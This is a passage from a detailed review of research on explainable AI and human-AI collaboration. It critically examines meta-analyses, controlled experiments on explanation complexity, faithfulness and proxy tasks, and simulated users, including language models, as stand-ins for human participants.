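Lipsey used a large collection of studies on programmes to reduce delinquency to argue that moderators are usually related to each other, so analyses that test one at a time can mislead. Such analyses are common, and *AutoAnalysis* also tests each moderator in a separate regression. A natural next step would be to enter explanations and relative ability into one regression, but only the experiments that also measured the AI alone could be included.

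The contrast between decision and creation tasks may be confounded by whether the person or the AI is the stronger partner. In the 2024 data on creation tasks, the combination of person and AI beat people alone by 0.52 and the AI alone by 1.07, so the person was probably stronger. In decision tasks, the combination beat people alone by 0.65 and the AI alone by only 0.22, so the AI was probably stronger. Combinations show more synergy when the person is stronger, whatever the task. The apparent advantage of creation tasks could therefore reflect what AI systems were bad at before mid-2023, in which case it would disappear as they improve.

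### Which characteristics replicated

The two analyses share a research team and a statistical method but almost no studies, so a moderator found in both is less likely to be an accident of one set of experiments.

| Characteristic | Studies from 2020 to 2023 | Studies of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is better alone | Larger gain over people alone when the AI is better, more synergy when the person is better | Larger gain over people alone when the AI is better (p = 0.007) |
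| Decision or creation | More synergy in creation tasks | AI's lead over people alone is wider in decision tasks (p < 0.001) |
| Type of data | Differences in gain and synergy | Differences in gain (p = 0.003) |
| Division of labour | No significant difference, only four effect sizes | Larger gain (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) |
| Crowd workers | No significant difference | Smaller gain (p < 0.001) |
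| Explanation | No significant difference | Larger gain (p = 0.002) |

The most clearly replicated finding is that people gain more from an AI that is better than they are at the task. This is useful but unsurprising, and relative ability isn't a property of the task alone. Whether the person or the AI is better at a given task can change when a developer releases a better model or an expert replaces a novice. Someone could still use the finding to make predictions after testing the person and the AI separately.

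The type of data mattered in both analyses, but a law would also have to specify which type benefits, and their results conflict on this. Schemmer and colleagues found much larger gains over unaided people for text than for tables. In the data from Vaccaro and colleagues, the gain was 0.41 for text, 0.84 for purely numerical data and 0.52 for mixtures of types. The second analysis includes experiments without explanations and groups its data differently, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but its figures don't support the idea that AI helps most with text.

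Division of labour means that the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. In one of the few early examples, physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. The AI was 93% accurate with this feedback and 87% without it, while the therapists alone were 75% accurate. But in the four early effect sizes, the average gain over people alone was smaller with a division of labour (0.16) than without one (0.64), the reverse of the later finding. These results are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

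Average synergy in the earlier data rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously described as a potential sign of progress. The rise did not continue, and the later figure of −0.35 is lower than the average for the earlier data. A stronger AI raises the standard that the combination has to beat, so people may have improved in absolute terms while synergy declined.

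None of the characteristics that replicated is specific to explanations. They help predict whether an AI system will be useful, but they don't help someone choose between a counterfactual and a list of weights. Both analyses record only whether an explanation was present, so they cannot link a task characteristic to an explanation property such as faithfulness or complexity.

### Explanations and feedback

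Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found one candidate law about when explanations help. They argued that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the AI. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, and most never found out whether their answers were right.

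A participant who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which of the AI's reasons go with correct predictions. Someone shown highlighted words in a hotel review might assume that the AI has found evidence of fraud. After seeing the correct answers for 20 reviews, the same person might notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights place names, and use the highlights to decide when to follow it.

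Berger and colleagues went back to all 74 papers and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after a case or block of cases. They then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without explanations.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without an explanation | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

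The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. When people had explanations, the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback had an effect as if it had none. When people had no explanations, the evidence slightly favored feedback having no effect.

The table shows the pattern that a conditional law would produce. Experiments with explanations had more synergy than those without them when people received feedback, but less when they didn't. Averaging over both situations could produce the null result that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Researchers can also easily establish before an experiment whether people will learn the right answer, which is harder to do for vaguer features such as "needs detail". But Berger and colleagues analysed the two rows separately, so they did not test the reversal itself, and most of the intervals overlap.

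The evidence for the top left cell is thin. It comes from seven tasks in five papers, and three of the tasks are from one paper. All seven were decision tasks, such as predicting reoffending, classifying leaves and answering questions from a law school admission test. The supplementary tables are also inconsistent, as one lists 98 effect sizes with feedback and the entries in another add up to 137.

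Confounding is a concern here too, because none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to only some participants. If the experiments with feedback also used an AI closer to people's own ability, or offered better incentives, those differences could explain the result. There is also little direct evidence of learning. If feedback works by teaching people how to read explanations, their performance should improve from case to case, but only one of the five papers tracked performance over time.

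Even if the pattern is real, it would apply to only some tasks. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, whereas a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A bank could train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, but what they learnt might not carry over to new applications.

The pattern would be fairly easy to test. An experiment could randomly assign people to four groups, with and without explanations and with and without feedback, while keeping the task and the AI the same. In the table, the effect of explanations is about 0.5 larger with feedback than without. If the true difference is that large, the experiment would need about 125 people per group, or 500 in total, by the formula for comparing two effects. An estimate from five papers is probably too high, though, and if the true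 difference were 0.25, the experiment would need about 2,000 people in total.

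## Experiments on complexity, and whether simple tasks predict real ones

Meta-analyses compare experiments that differ in many ways, so they can rarely show which difference changed the results. A controlled experiment can change one property of an explanation, such as its length, and keep everything else the same. If the change has the same effect on several tasks, that is evidence for a general law. If it helps on one task but hurts on another, that may be evidence for a conditional law.

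Most of these experiments use proxy tasks, simplified tasks that stand in for real ones. A regularity found this way is useful to a bank or hospital only if it also holds for the work people do there.

### Rules about aliens

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different kinds of complexity have the same effect on different tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim were coauthors, and the experiments covered some of the features they had listed in 2017, such as the number of cognitive chunks.

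Participants saw a list of rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system, though the researchers had written them by hand. In one setting, the rules specified which foods an alien would like under conditions such as rainy weather. In the other, they specified which drugs suited its symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

The researchers varied three kinds of complexity:

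- Size: the list had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the outcome in each line had 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts: the list used 1, 3 or 5 of them, either defined under a name or spelled out wherever they applied. A bank's rules, for example, could define "unstable income" once or repeat the full definition each time.
- Repetition: each condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

Each participant did three tasks. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that followed from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules. In the counterfactual task, they worked out whether changing one condition would change whether a recommendation was correct.

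Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each kind of complexity in each setting, but analysed only 367. They excluded the others, almost all for failing practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules fairly well. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medical setting | Recipe setting |
|---|---|---|
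| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Concepts named separately instead of spelled out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more term in each outcome | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Both effects of new concepts were significant in both settings after correction for multiple tests, and repetition had no significant effect in either. The effects of size were significant in only one setting. Lage and colleagues write that this was the recipe setting, but the p-values in their table indicate that it was the medical one.

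Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The researchers designed the questions to require every concept, but people could skim past lines that didn't apply. The extra time for concepts may therefore reflect additional steps of reasoning as much as the difficulty of new ideas.

People were also slower when concepts were named and defined separately, even though this broke long rules into smaller parts. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the list harder to scan.

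No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would make the effects appear in accuracy. Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, perhaps partly because online workers are paid per task and earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

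### How general the pattern is

The results were consistent between the two settings. Of the 21 effects of task or complexity that were significant in at least one setting, 19 clearly had the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one of the settings. But the settings had the same logical structure and differed only in their wording and in how serious the decisions seemed, so their agreement is closer to a successful replication than to evidence about a new kind of problem.

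Lage and colleagues also report that complexity had similar effects on all three tasks. People were usually fastest at simulation and slowest at the counterfactual task, but extra complexity slowed them down in each. A general law depends on this kind of regularity across tasks, and few other experiments have looked for it.

The evidence for consistency across tasks is weaker than the evidence for consistency across settings, because it comes from comparing graphs. The statistical analysis allowed some tasks to take longer than others but assumed that an extra concept added the same time to each, so it could not have detected a difference in that added time. The tasks also overlap. Lage and colleagues think people probably began verification and counterfactual questions by simulating the system's answer. If so, anything that slows simulation would slow all three tasks.

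Even if this pattern held reliably, it would not predict whether explanations are useful, because every participant had one and could not have answered the questions without it. The experiments show which rules people can apply quickly, but not whether those rules would help someone with a decision they could also make without them.

### Predicting a model and using its advice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring usefulness. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each feature, and others saw only the features and the prediction, which amounts to AI-only support. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all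 the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The same people did both tasks with the same explanation, which avoids much of the confounding in comparisons between studies.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were much better at predicting its output. Average errors on this task differed by up to $129,000 between groups. But these people followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The groups' errors in estimating prices differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

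Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its output and made little difference to their ordinary price estimates, but it made them worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet at $1.5 million. Groups that saw weights moved away from the model's price less than groups that did not, and people who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

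The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high and produced the same pattern. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had overwhelmed people, causing them to overlook the strange layout unless they had already studied the apartment.

The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing some participants a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before, but with it there was no significant difference.

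These results suggest a conditional law: showing people how a model works makes them miss its mistakes unless something first makes them examine the case. A hospital could easily check this condition in advance by finding out whether its doctors form their own opinion before they see the model's. But the evidence comes from lay people, one kind of simple model and a few unusual apartments.

In a later analysis of the first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight feature weights were worse than the other groups at predicting the model's output. Showing the weights helped only when the model had few features, so a law about transparency would also have to account for complexity.

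### From a proxy task to a decision

Lage's tasks and the guessing step in the apartment experiments are proxies, since people rarely need to predict a model's output for its own sake. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to decisions.

The experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that gave one of two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four similar plates, and the other kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted whether the AI would judge it to be above a certain level. In the decision experiment, 102 people made that judgement themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw only the answer and 18 had no AI.

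| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on people's preferences would have chosen the similar plates after the proxy experiment but the ingredient lists after the decision experiment. Most people making decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but people were better at catching the AI's errors with the similar plates.

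Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to differences in effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can simply accept the answer. People doing the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that people making decisions trusted the AI rather than make the effort to check the ingredients.

A small follow-up gives this some support. Eleven people, mainly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, which may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy experiment.

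Amarasinghe and colleagues cite this work as evidence that performance on a proxy task does not predict performance on a real one, but the results are less conclusive. The two explanations tied on the proxy task, and there was no significant difference in overall accuracy on the decision task either, so the proxy result matched the real one on that measure. The proxy task did not predict that the explanations would differ when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but a comparison of two explanations cannot show how often proxy results mislead.

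The overall tie between similar plates and ingredient lists also depends on how often the AI is right. Based on the table, if the AI is right 75% of the time, people would be correct 74% of the time with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. If it is right only half the time, they would be correct 70.5% of the time with similar plates and 64.5% with ingredient lists. Above an AI accuracy of about 83%, ingredient lists would come out slightly ahead, although their three-point advantage when the AI was right could easily be due to chance. A law might therefore need to include the AI's error rate as a task characteristic.

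The decision experiment's estimate of usefulness is also less certain than it seems. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the AI's answer alone, a difference Buçinca and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.02). But their test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, and only 19 people were in the group without explanations, so chance could more easily produce this gain than the p-value indicates.

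### How real a task has to be

Judging photographs of food for an online study is itself a simplified version of a real decision. In the fraud studies described earlier, the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared under more realistic conditions. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several conditions at once, so their experiment does not show which change removed the benefit.

Experimenters can easily overlook whether their choice of cases is realistic. The retailer's system automatically approved 82.1% of purchases and rejected 3.2%, leaving analysts mainly with those it was unsure about. An experiment with randomly chosen purchases would mostly test explanations of decisions that no analyst reviews. The earlier study by Jesus and colleagues also used these uncertain cases, but its conclusions still did not hold.

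Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that a convincing test needs the real task, real data, the people who do the work and a design that isolates what the explanation adds. This is good advice for a company choosing a method for one job, but such tests are an expensive way to find general laws, and they do not show which details of the job matter.

### Ratings and performance

Asking people which explanation they find useful is easier than running any of these tests. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) found that it can give the wrong answer even when people rate explanations for the same task they are doing. In the study, 36 people with a background in computer science tried to predict the output of programs that judge whether ChatGPT or a person wrote a text.

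Participants studied a detector's decisions on some texts and predicted its decisions on others. They then saw explanations for the texts they had studied and made the same predictions again. Different people saw explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which produces if-then rules.

| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after explanations | Average usefulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
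| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.9 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.5 |

LIME had the highest ratings but reduced accuracy, and it was the only method with a significant effect on accuracy. SHAP scored best on most of the computed measures of faithfulness and stability, but its small benefit to accuracy could be due to chance. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may also have mattered, since LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP scored every word. The groups were too small to rank the three methods with confidence, but the drop in accuracy with LIME is hard to reconcile with its high ratings.

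The study also shows how much results can vary within one kind of proxy task. Schoenegger and colleagues adapted their design from Hase and Bansal, who found that LIME helped with census records but hardly at all with film reviews. On the text detectors, LIME lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. People have a better idea of which words make a film review positive than of which features suggest that a machine wrote a text. If that explains the difference, a law about forward simulation would have to include how familiar people are with the features the model uses.

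*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and performance, using language models in place of human participants. The models' accuracy in a forward simulation test was 35.8% without explanations and 39.2% with SHAP values, performance metrics and a written explanation. Differences in accuracy between conditions were not significant, but average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.9.

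### The case for proxy tasks

Researchers continue to use proxy tasks. For example, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rule-based and weight-based explanations on forward and counterfactual simulation. One defence of such work is that a proxy task can isolate a mechanism, such as the effect of inaccurate explanations, even if its results don't show which method a hospital should buy.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The AI's answer depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so differences in length or style could not explain the results.

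| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People predicted the AI's answers significantly less accurately with heatmaps that were 70% faithful than with ones that were 100% faithful, but dropping to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which people do little better than guess, so making a poor explanation slightly more faithful would not help. They could not tell whether 85% was worse than 100%. Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, so faithfulness was not enough by itself.

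No experiment with real models could have controlled faithfulness this precisely, because nobody knows the perfect explanation of a real model. There is also some evidence that faithfulness matters in decisions. Baer and colleagues describe experiments in which people performed worse when given wrong explanations, with Morrison and colleagues testing bird identification and Spitzer and colleagues testing architectural styles. This supports the idea that badly wrong explanations do harm beyond the proxy task, but it doesn't show that the threshold is in the same place.

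Baer and colleagues also argue that explanations must at least help people predict a model's decisions, and that those that fail to do so under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. If so, researchers could use cheap proxy tests to rule out methods before running more expensive tests.

Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that being able to predict a model is either necessary or sufficient for making better decisions with it. The apartment experiments show that it is not sufficient, since people who were better at predicting the model did not use its advice better. It may not be necessary either. If an explanation lists bacon among the ingredients on a plate that holds only fruit, a person can see that the AI has made a mistake even if they could not predict its answer for the next plate. Failing a proxy test is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but a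 poor reason to reject one designed to expose errors.

A proxy task can also identify a real mechanism and correctly measure the benefit of reading each explanation, yet rank methods wrongly because it doesn't measure how often people would choose to read it. Suppose explanation A improves accuracy by 10 percentage points when people study it, and explanation B by 6 points. A ranks higher in a proxy task, where everyone has to study the explanation. At work, people might study A in only 20% of cases, because it is demanding, and B in 60%. If an explanation has no effect when people ignore it, A adds 2 points on average and B adds 3.6.

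This suggests measuring attention separately in the real setting, which would take fewer resources than testing every method there. It is still unknown whether the two measurements together would predict usefulness, since people may also trust an AI more because it offers an explanation, even if they haven't read it.

A direct test of whether proxy tasks predict real ones would have one group use several explanation methods in a proxy task and another group use the same methods to make the corresponding decisions. Two methods would be too few, because their rankings in the two tasks would match half the time by chance. With four methods, the rankings would match exactly by chance only about 4% of the time (1 in 24). Each method would need enough participants to make its rank reliable, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison on several kinds of decision to learn where the proxy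 can be trusted.

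## Simulated users as a way to test many tasks

A program that simulates participants can try far more combinations of task and explanation than researchers could test with people. Researchers can then recruit people to test the promising ones.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trained a separate machine-learning model, called an agent, for each pairing of a task with an explanation method. The agent receives what a participant would see and learns from examples to give the right answer. If it does well on new cases, the explanation probably contains information that the task requires.

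People also did two of the tasks, with 20 participants for each explanation. In a what-if task, participants judged whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. In a debugging task, they judged whether someone had filled gaps in the model's training data with the average value. One of the explanations, GAM, is a model that people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

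| Explanation | What-if: agent | What-if: people | Debugging: agent | Debugging: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

People were much less accurate than the agents, but the same methods helped both. LIME was best for what-if questions, and SHAP and GAM were best for debugging, so no single ranking of methods fits both tasks.

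LIME may have won partly because SHAP weights, as Chen and colleagues point out, cannot be read as slopes. But LIME and SHAP weights differ in several ways, so these results don't show which difference mattered.

Nofshin and colleagues therefore gave their simulated users explanations built to have particular properties. Their procedure, XAIsim2real, uses simulations to predict which property will help with each task and then tests the predictions on people.

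### Three properties as formulas

Every explanation in the study is a feature attribution, a list of weights w for an input x. Each property has a loss, and a lower loss means the explanation has more of that property.

sparsity loss = number of weights that are not zero

faithfulness loss = average of (f(x′) − w·x′)² over inputs x′ near x

robustness loss = largest value of ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ within a distance r of x

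In the faithfulness formula, f(x′) is the model's output for a nearby input, and w·x′, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, is the output the explanation implies. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, the loss is the share of nearby inputs for which the explanation implies the wrong answer. In the robustness formula, w′ is the explanation for x′. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their weights are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 5. These formulas are one choice among many competing definitions.

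The researchers made four kinds of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. They made each as faithful as its other properties allowed. Sparse explanations kept two weights. Robust explanations used the same weights for every input, which brings the robustness loss to zero. This is an extreme form of robustness because the explanation describes the whole model rather than a single prediction.

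### The simulated user and the 18 conditions

The simulated users did three tasks:

- Forbidden features: decide whether the model used a prohibited feature. The answer is yes if removing the feature would change the output.
- Counterfactual simulation: decide whether the output would go up or down if one feature changed by a given amount.
- Forward simulation: predict the model's output.

Each simulated user is a decision tree at most two questions deep, because the researchers assumed that people would struggle to learn longer chains of logic in one session. The tree learns from ten examples, and its numerical inputs are rounded to one significant figure.

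The simulated user has either unlimited or limited attention. In forward simulation, the user with unlimited attention receives the full weighted sum w·x. The user with limited attention receives a sum of only the two features with the largest weights, like someone too overwhelmed to work through the whole list.

Nofshin and colleagues also built three artificial models to explain. In the "sparse" model, the output depends on one of two features, and a third feature determines which. The "wiggle" model has ten features and switches between four sets of weights. The "trend plus wiggle" model combines a steady trend with short waves. The researchers compared all four explanations in each of the 18 combinations of three tasks, three models and two users.

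Faithful explanations were best for detecting a forbidden feature, most clearly on the wiggle model, where the feature's influence was often small but not zero. Robust explanations were best for counterfactual simulation on the trend-plus-wiggle model. In forward simulation on the sparse model, faithful and sparse explanations tied for the user with unlimited attention, but sparse ones were best for the user with limited attention.

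The forward-simulation result follows almost directly from how the researchers built the simulated user. A sparse explanation has only two weights, so a user who adds up only two features loses nothing. The faithful explanation would also have been sparse on this model, but the researchers replaced its zeros with weights of 0.6 and −0.6 to make the two explanations differ. The simulation therefore shows what follows from an assumption about attention, and only an experiment with people can test it.

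### Why a robust explanation can beat a faithful one

The result for counterfactual simulation is less obvious. A version of the trend-plus-wiggle model with one feature, x, between 0 and 1 shows how it arises:

f(x) = 20x + 5 sin(20x)

The first term is a trend that adds 20 points from one end of the range to the other. The second is a wave that repeats about every 0.31. (The study's version adds up several features, some of which have falling or nearly flat trends.)

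At x = 0.45, the score is 11.1 and the curve's slope is −71 because the wave is falling steeply. A faithful attribution gives the feature a weight of −71 here and a different weight elsewhere, while a robust attribution follows the trend and gives it a weight of 20 everywhere.

| Change in x | Actual change in score | Change implied by the faithful weight | Change implied by the robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
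| +0.3 | +7.2 | −21.3 | +6.0 |
| +0.02 | −1.5 | −1.4 | +0.4 |

The faithful weight gives the right direction for the small change and the wrong one for the large change, while the robust weight does the reverse. The faithful weight is wrong about the large change at roughly 40% of the possible starting points, because the curve slopes downwards there even though raising x by 0.3 always raises the score.

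So the size of the change in the question determines which explanation is better. In a sample question from the study, a measurement of about 4 falls by 15. If the screen uses the model's own units, that fall spans dozens of waves, and the trend alone determines the answer.

The example also raises doubts about whether robustness is the property that helps. Suppose each weight is the slope of a line, with a constant added so that the line starts at the right height. Within 0.05 of x = 0.45, the faithful line has an average squared error of about 0.3 and the trend line about 9. Within 0.3, the distance the question covers, the faithful line's error is about 310 and the trend line's about 13, so the "robust" explanation is the more faithful of the two. Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness on this model only within 0.05, where the robust explanation had a loss of 23.7 and the faithful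 one 3.3.

The simulation result therefore fits two candidate laws. What-if questions may need robust explanations, or they may need explanations that are faithful over a range as wide as the change in question. The simulations give some support to the second law, because sparse, robust explanations also never changed, yet they did worse than robust ones that covered every feature. The two laws also imply different results for small changes, so an experiment that varied the size of the change could distinguish between them.

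### The test with people

The researchers selected four conditions to test with people: the forbidden-features task on the wiggle model, counterfactual simulation on the trend-plus-wiggle model, and forward simulation on the sparse model, with and without time pressure. Time pressure stood in for limited attention. Participants treated imaginary aliens, as in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, and the explanation appeared as advice from an "alien researcher".

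Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Four conditions with four explanations each made 16 groups with a median size of 10 people. Participants studied ten examples with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy and then answered 30 questions.

The simulations had produced 17 predictions that one explanation would beat another. Seven held when all participants were included, among them all three about forbidden features. None of the five about time pressure did. Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 held. In that half, sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure, as predicted, but faithful explanations still did not beat robust ones. The effect of limited attention was confirmed only in the better-scoring half, though the paper's abstract describes it as confirmed with real users.

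No clear result went against a prediction. The four conditions allowed 24 comparisons between pairs of explanations, and the seven for which the simulations predicted no difference also showed none. This is weak evidence because the groups were small. By the earlier sample-size formula, ten people per group give 80% power only for differences of about 1.25 standard deviations, and correcting for multiple comparisons increases that minimum. The ten predictions that failed for all participants could still be right. For the same reason, the experiment cannot establish one of the four main hypotheses, that faithful and sparse explanations are equally good for forward simulation without time pressure.

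Restricting the analysis to the top half is harder to defend, because it selects people by the outcome that the experiment measures. Suppose explanation A confuses half its readers, who score 12 out of 30, and helps the other half, who score 28. Everyone with explanation B scores 20. Both explanations average 20, so a hospital would gain nothing on average by giving all its doctors A instead of B. But if we compare only the top halves, A's readers score eight points higher.

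Looking at the top half was reasonable because scores in some groups clustered near 30 and near 15, the score expected from guessing, which suggests that only some people had worked out how to use the explanation. But the 13 confirmed predictions describe about 78 of the 287 people recruited. Researchers could avoid this problem by grouping people by something measured before the test, such as the strategies they wrote down.

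Of the 30 test questions, ten were ones the simulated user had answered correctly with the explanation expected to be best. These were balanced by ten it had answered wrongly with that explanation, and the last ten were ones where the explanation had made no difference. This was a sensible way to look for an effect with few questions, but the resulting scores don't estimate how large the effect would be on ordinary cases. The researchers had also designed the models to create trade-offs between properties and picked the four conditions from the ten that showed differences in simulation. The experiment therefore tests whether simulation predicts the direction of an effect correctly when it finds a strong one. It provides little evidence about the eight conditions where simulation found no difference.

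Participants' written strategies suggest that one prediction may have come true for the wrong reason. In counterfactual simulation, some people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the trend from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore. If so, the robust explanations helped mainly because they left people free to find the pattern themselves. Testing this would have required a group without explanations. The study had no such group, so its results show how the explanations compare with each other but not whether they are more useful than no explanation.

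### What happens when one part changes

Nofshin and colleagues present their results as links between tasks and properties, but each link also depends on the model and the user.

Changing the model can remove the effect. On the trend-plus-wiggle model, all four explanations did equally well in the forbidden-features task, because the model always uses the feature, so the answer is always yes. If a model depends on a single feature in a simple way, the same short list of weights can be faithful, sparse and robust, so there is no need to choose between these properties.

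In simulation, faithful and sparse explanations did equally well with one user, but sparse ones did better with another. The researchers suggest this might explain why earlier experiments on forward simulation gave conflicting results about whether short explanations help, though the weak results under time pressure leave that open.

Under all these changes, the explanation still has to contain the fact the person needs, in a usable form, which is close to a truism. To make a prediction from this, someone has to know how the model behaves over the range the task covers and how much of the explanation people will work through. Nofshin and colleagues knew how their models behaved because they had written them. When they tried to generate explanations for an unknown model by random sampling, the explanations had such similar properties that there was little to compare.

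A bank could still test its own model by changing applications by amounts that applicants might realistically manage and counting how often the model's local slope gives the wrong direction. If that happened often, the worked example suggests that rejected applicants would need an explanation that covers a wider range.

Real data provide evidence that the model's behaviour matters. In *Rules or Weights?*, 340 people predicted a neural network's output using feature weights, a small decision tree or a mixture of both. On wine data, where the relationships were closer to linear, people who had learnt from weights were right 72.3% of the time after the explanation was removed, compared with 63.9% for those who had learnt from a tree. On mushroom data, which were less linear, people did better while they could see the tree (78.7%) than while they could see the weights (65.6%). The mushroom tree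 was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, so the model's behaviour may not be the only cause.

### Simulating how people reason

A decision tree that learns from ten examples may reach the same answers as a person through different steps. *CoAX* and *Rules or Weights?*, which share authors with each other and with XAIsim2real, instead model the steps people describe.

*CoAX* asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's output. With signed feature weights, all of them ended up roughly adding the weights for and against each answer. With unsigned weights, they used several strategies, including mistakenly treating the weights as the features. *CoAX* then turned each strategy into a program with limited memory and fitted it to the answers from its main experiment. Random answering best described about 14% of participants.

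These programs matched individual answers more closely than decision trees, neural networks or a method that copies the most similar earlier case. But with signed weights, the neural network scored better than the *CoAX* model on a standard measure that penalises extra complexity (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The programs' average accuracy across groups correlated with people's at 0.99 in *CoAX* and 0.91 in *Rules or Weights?*. However, the researchers had first adjusted the programs to the same people's answers, so these figures show that the programs can reproduce known results. Predicting results for a new task would be a much harder test.

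### Language models as participants

Language models need no such adjustment, since researchers can describe the experiment to them. An early attempt, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), repeated a comparison of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the match varied between models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers.

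In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 language models. They compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Task in the human study | What the study compared | Average correlation for the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to make a prediction | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
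| Deciding with AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Responding to film recommendations | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Improving a model | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Considering advice after a loan refusal | Plans of varying cost | 0.51 |

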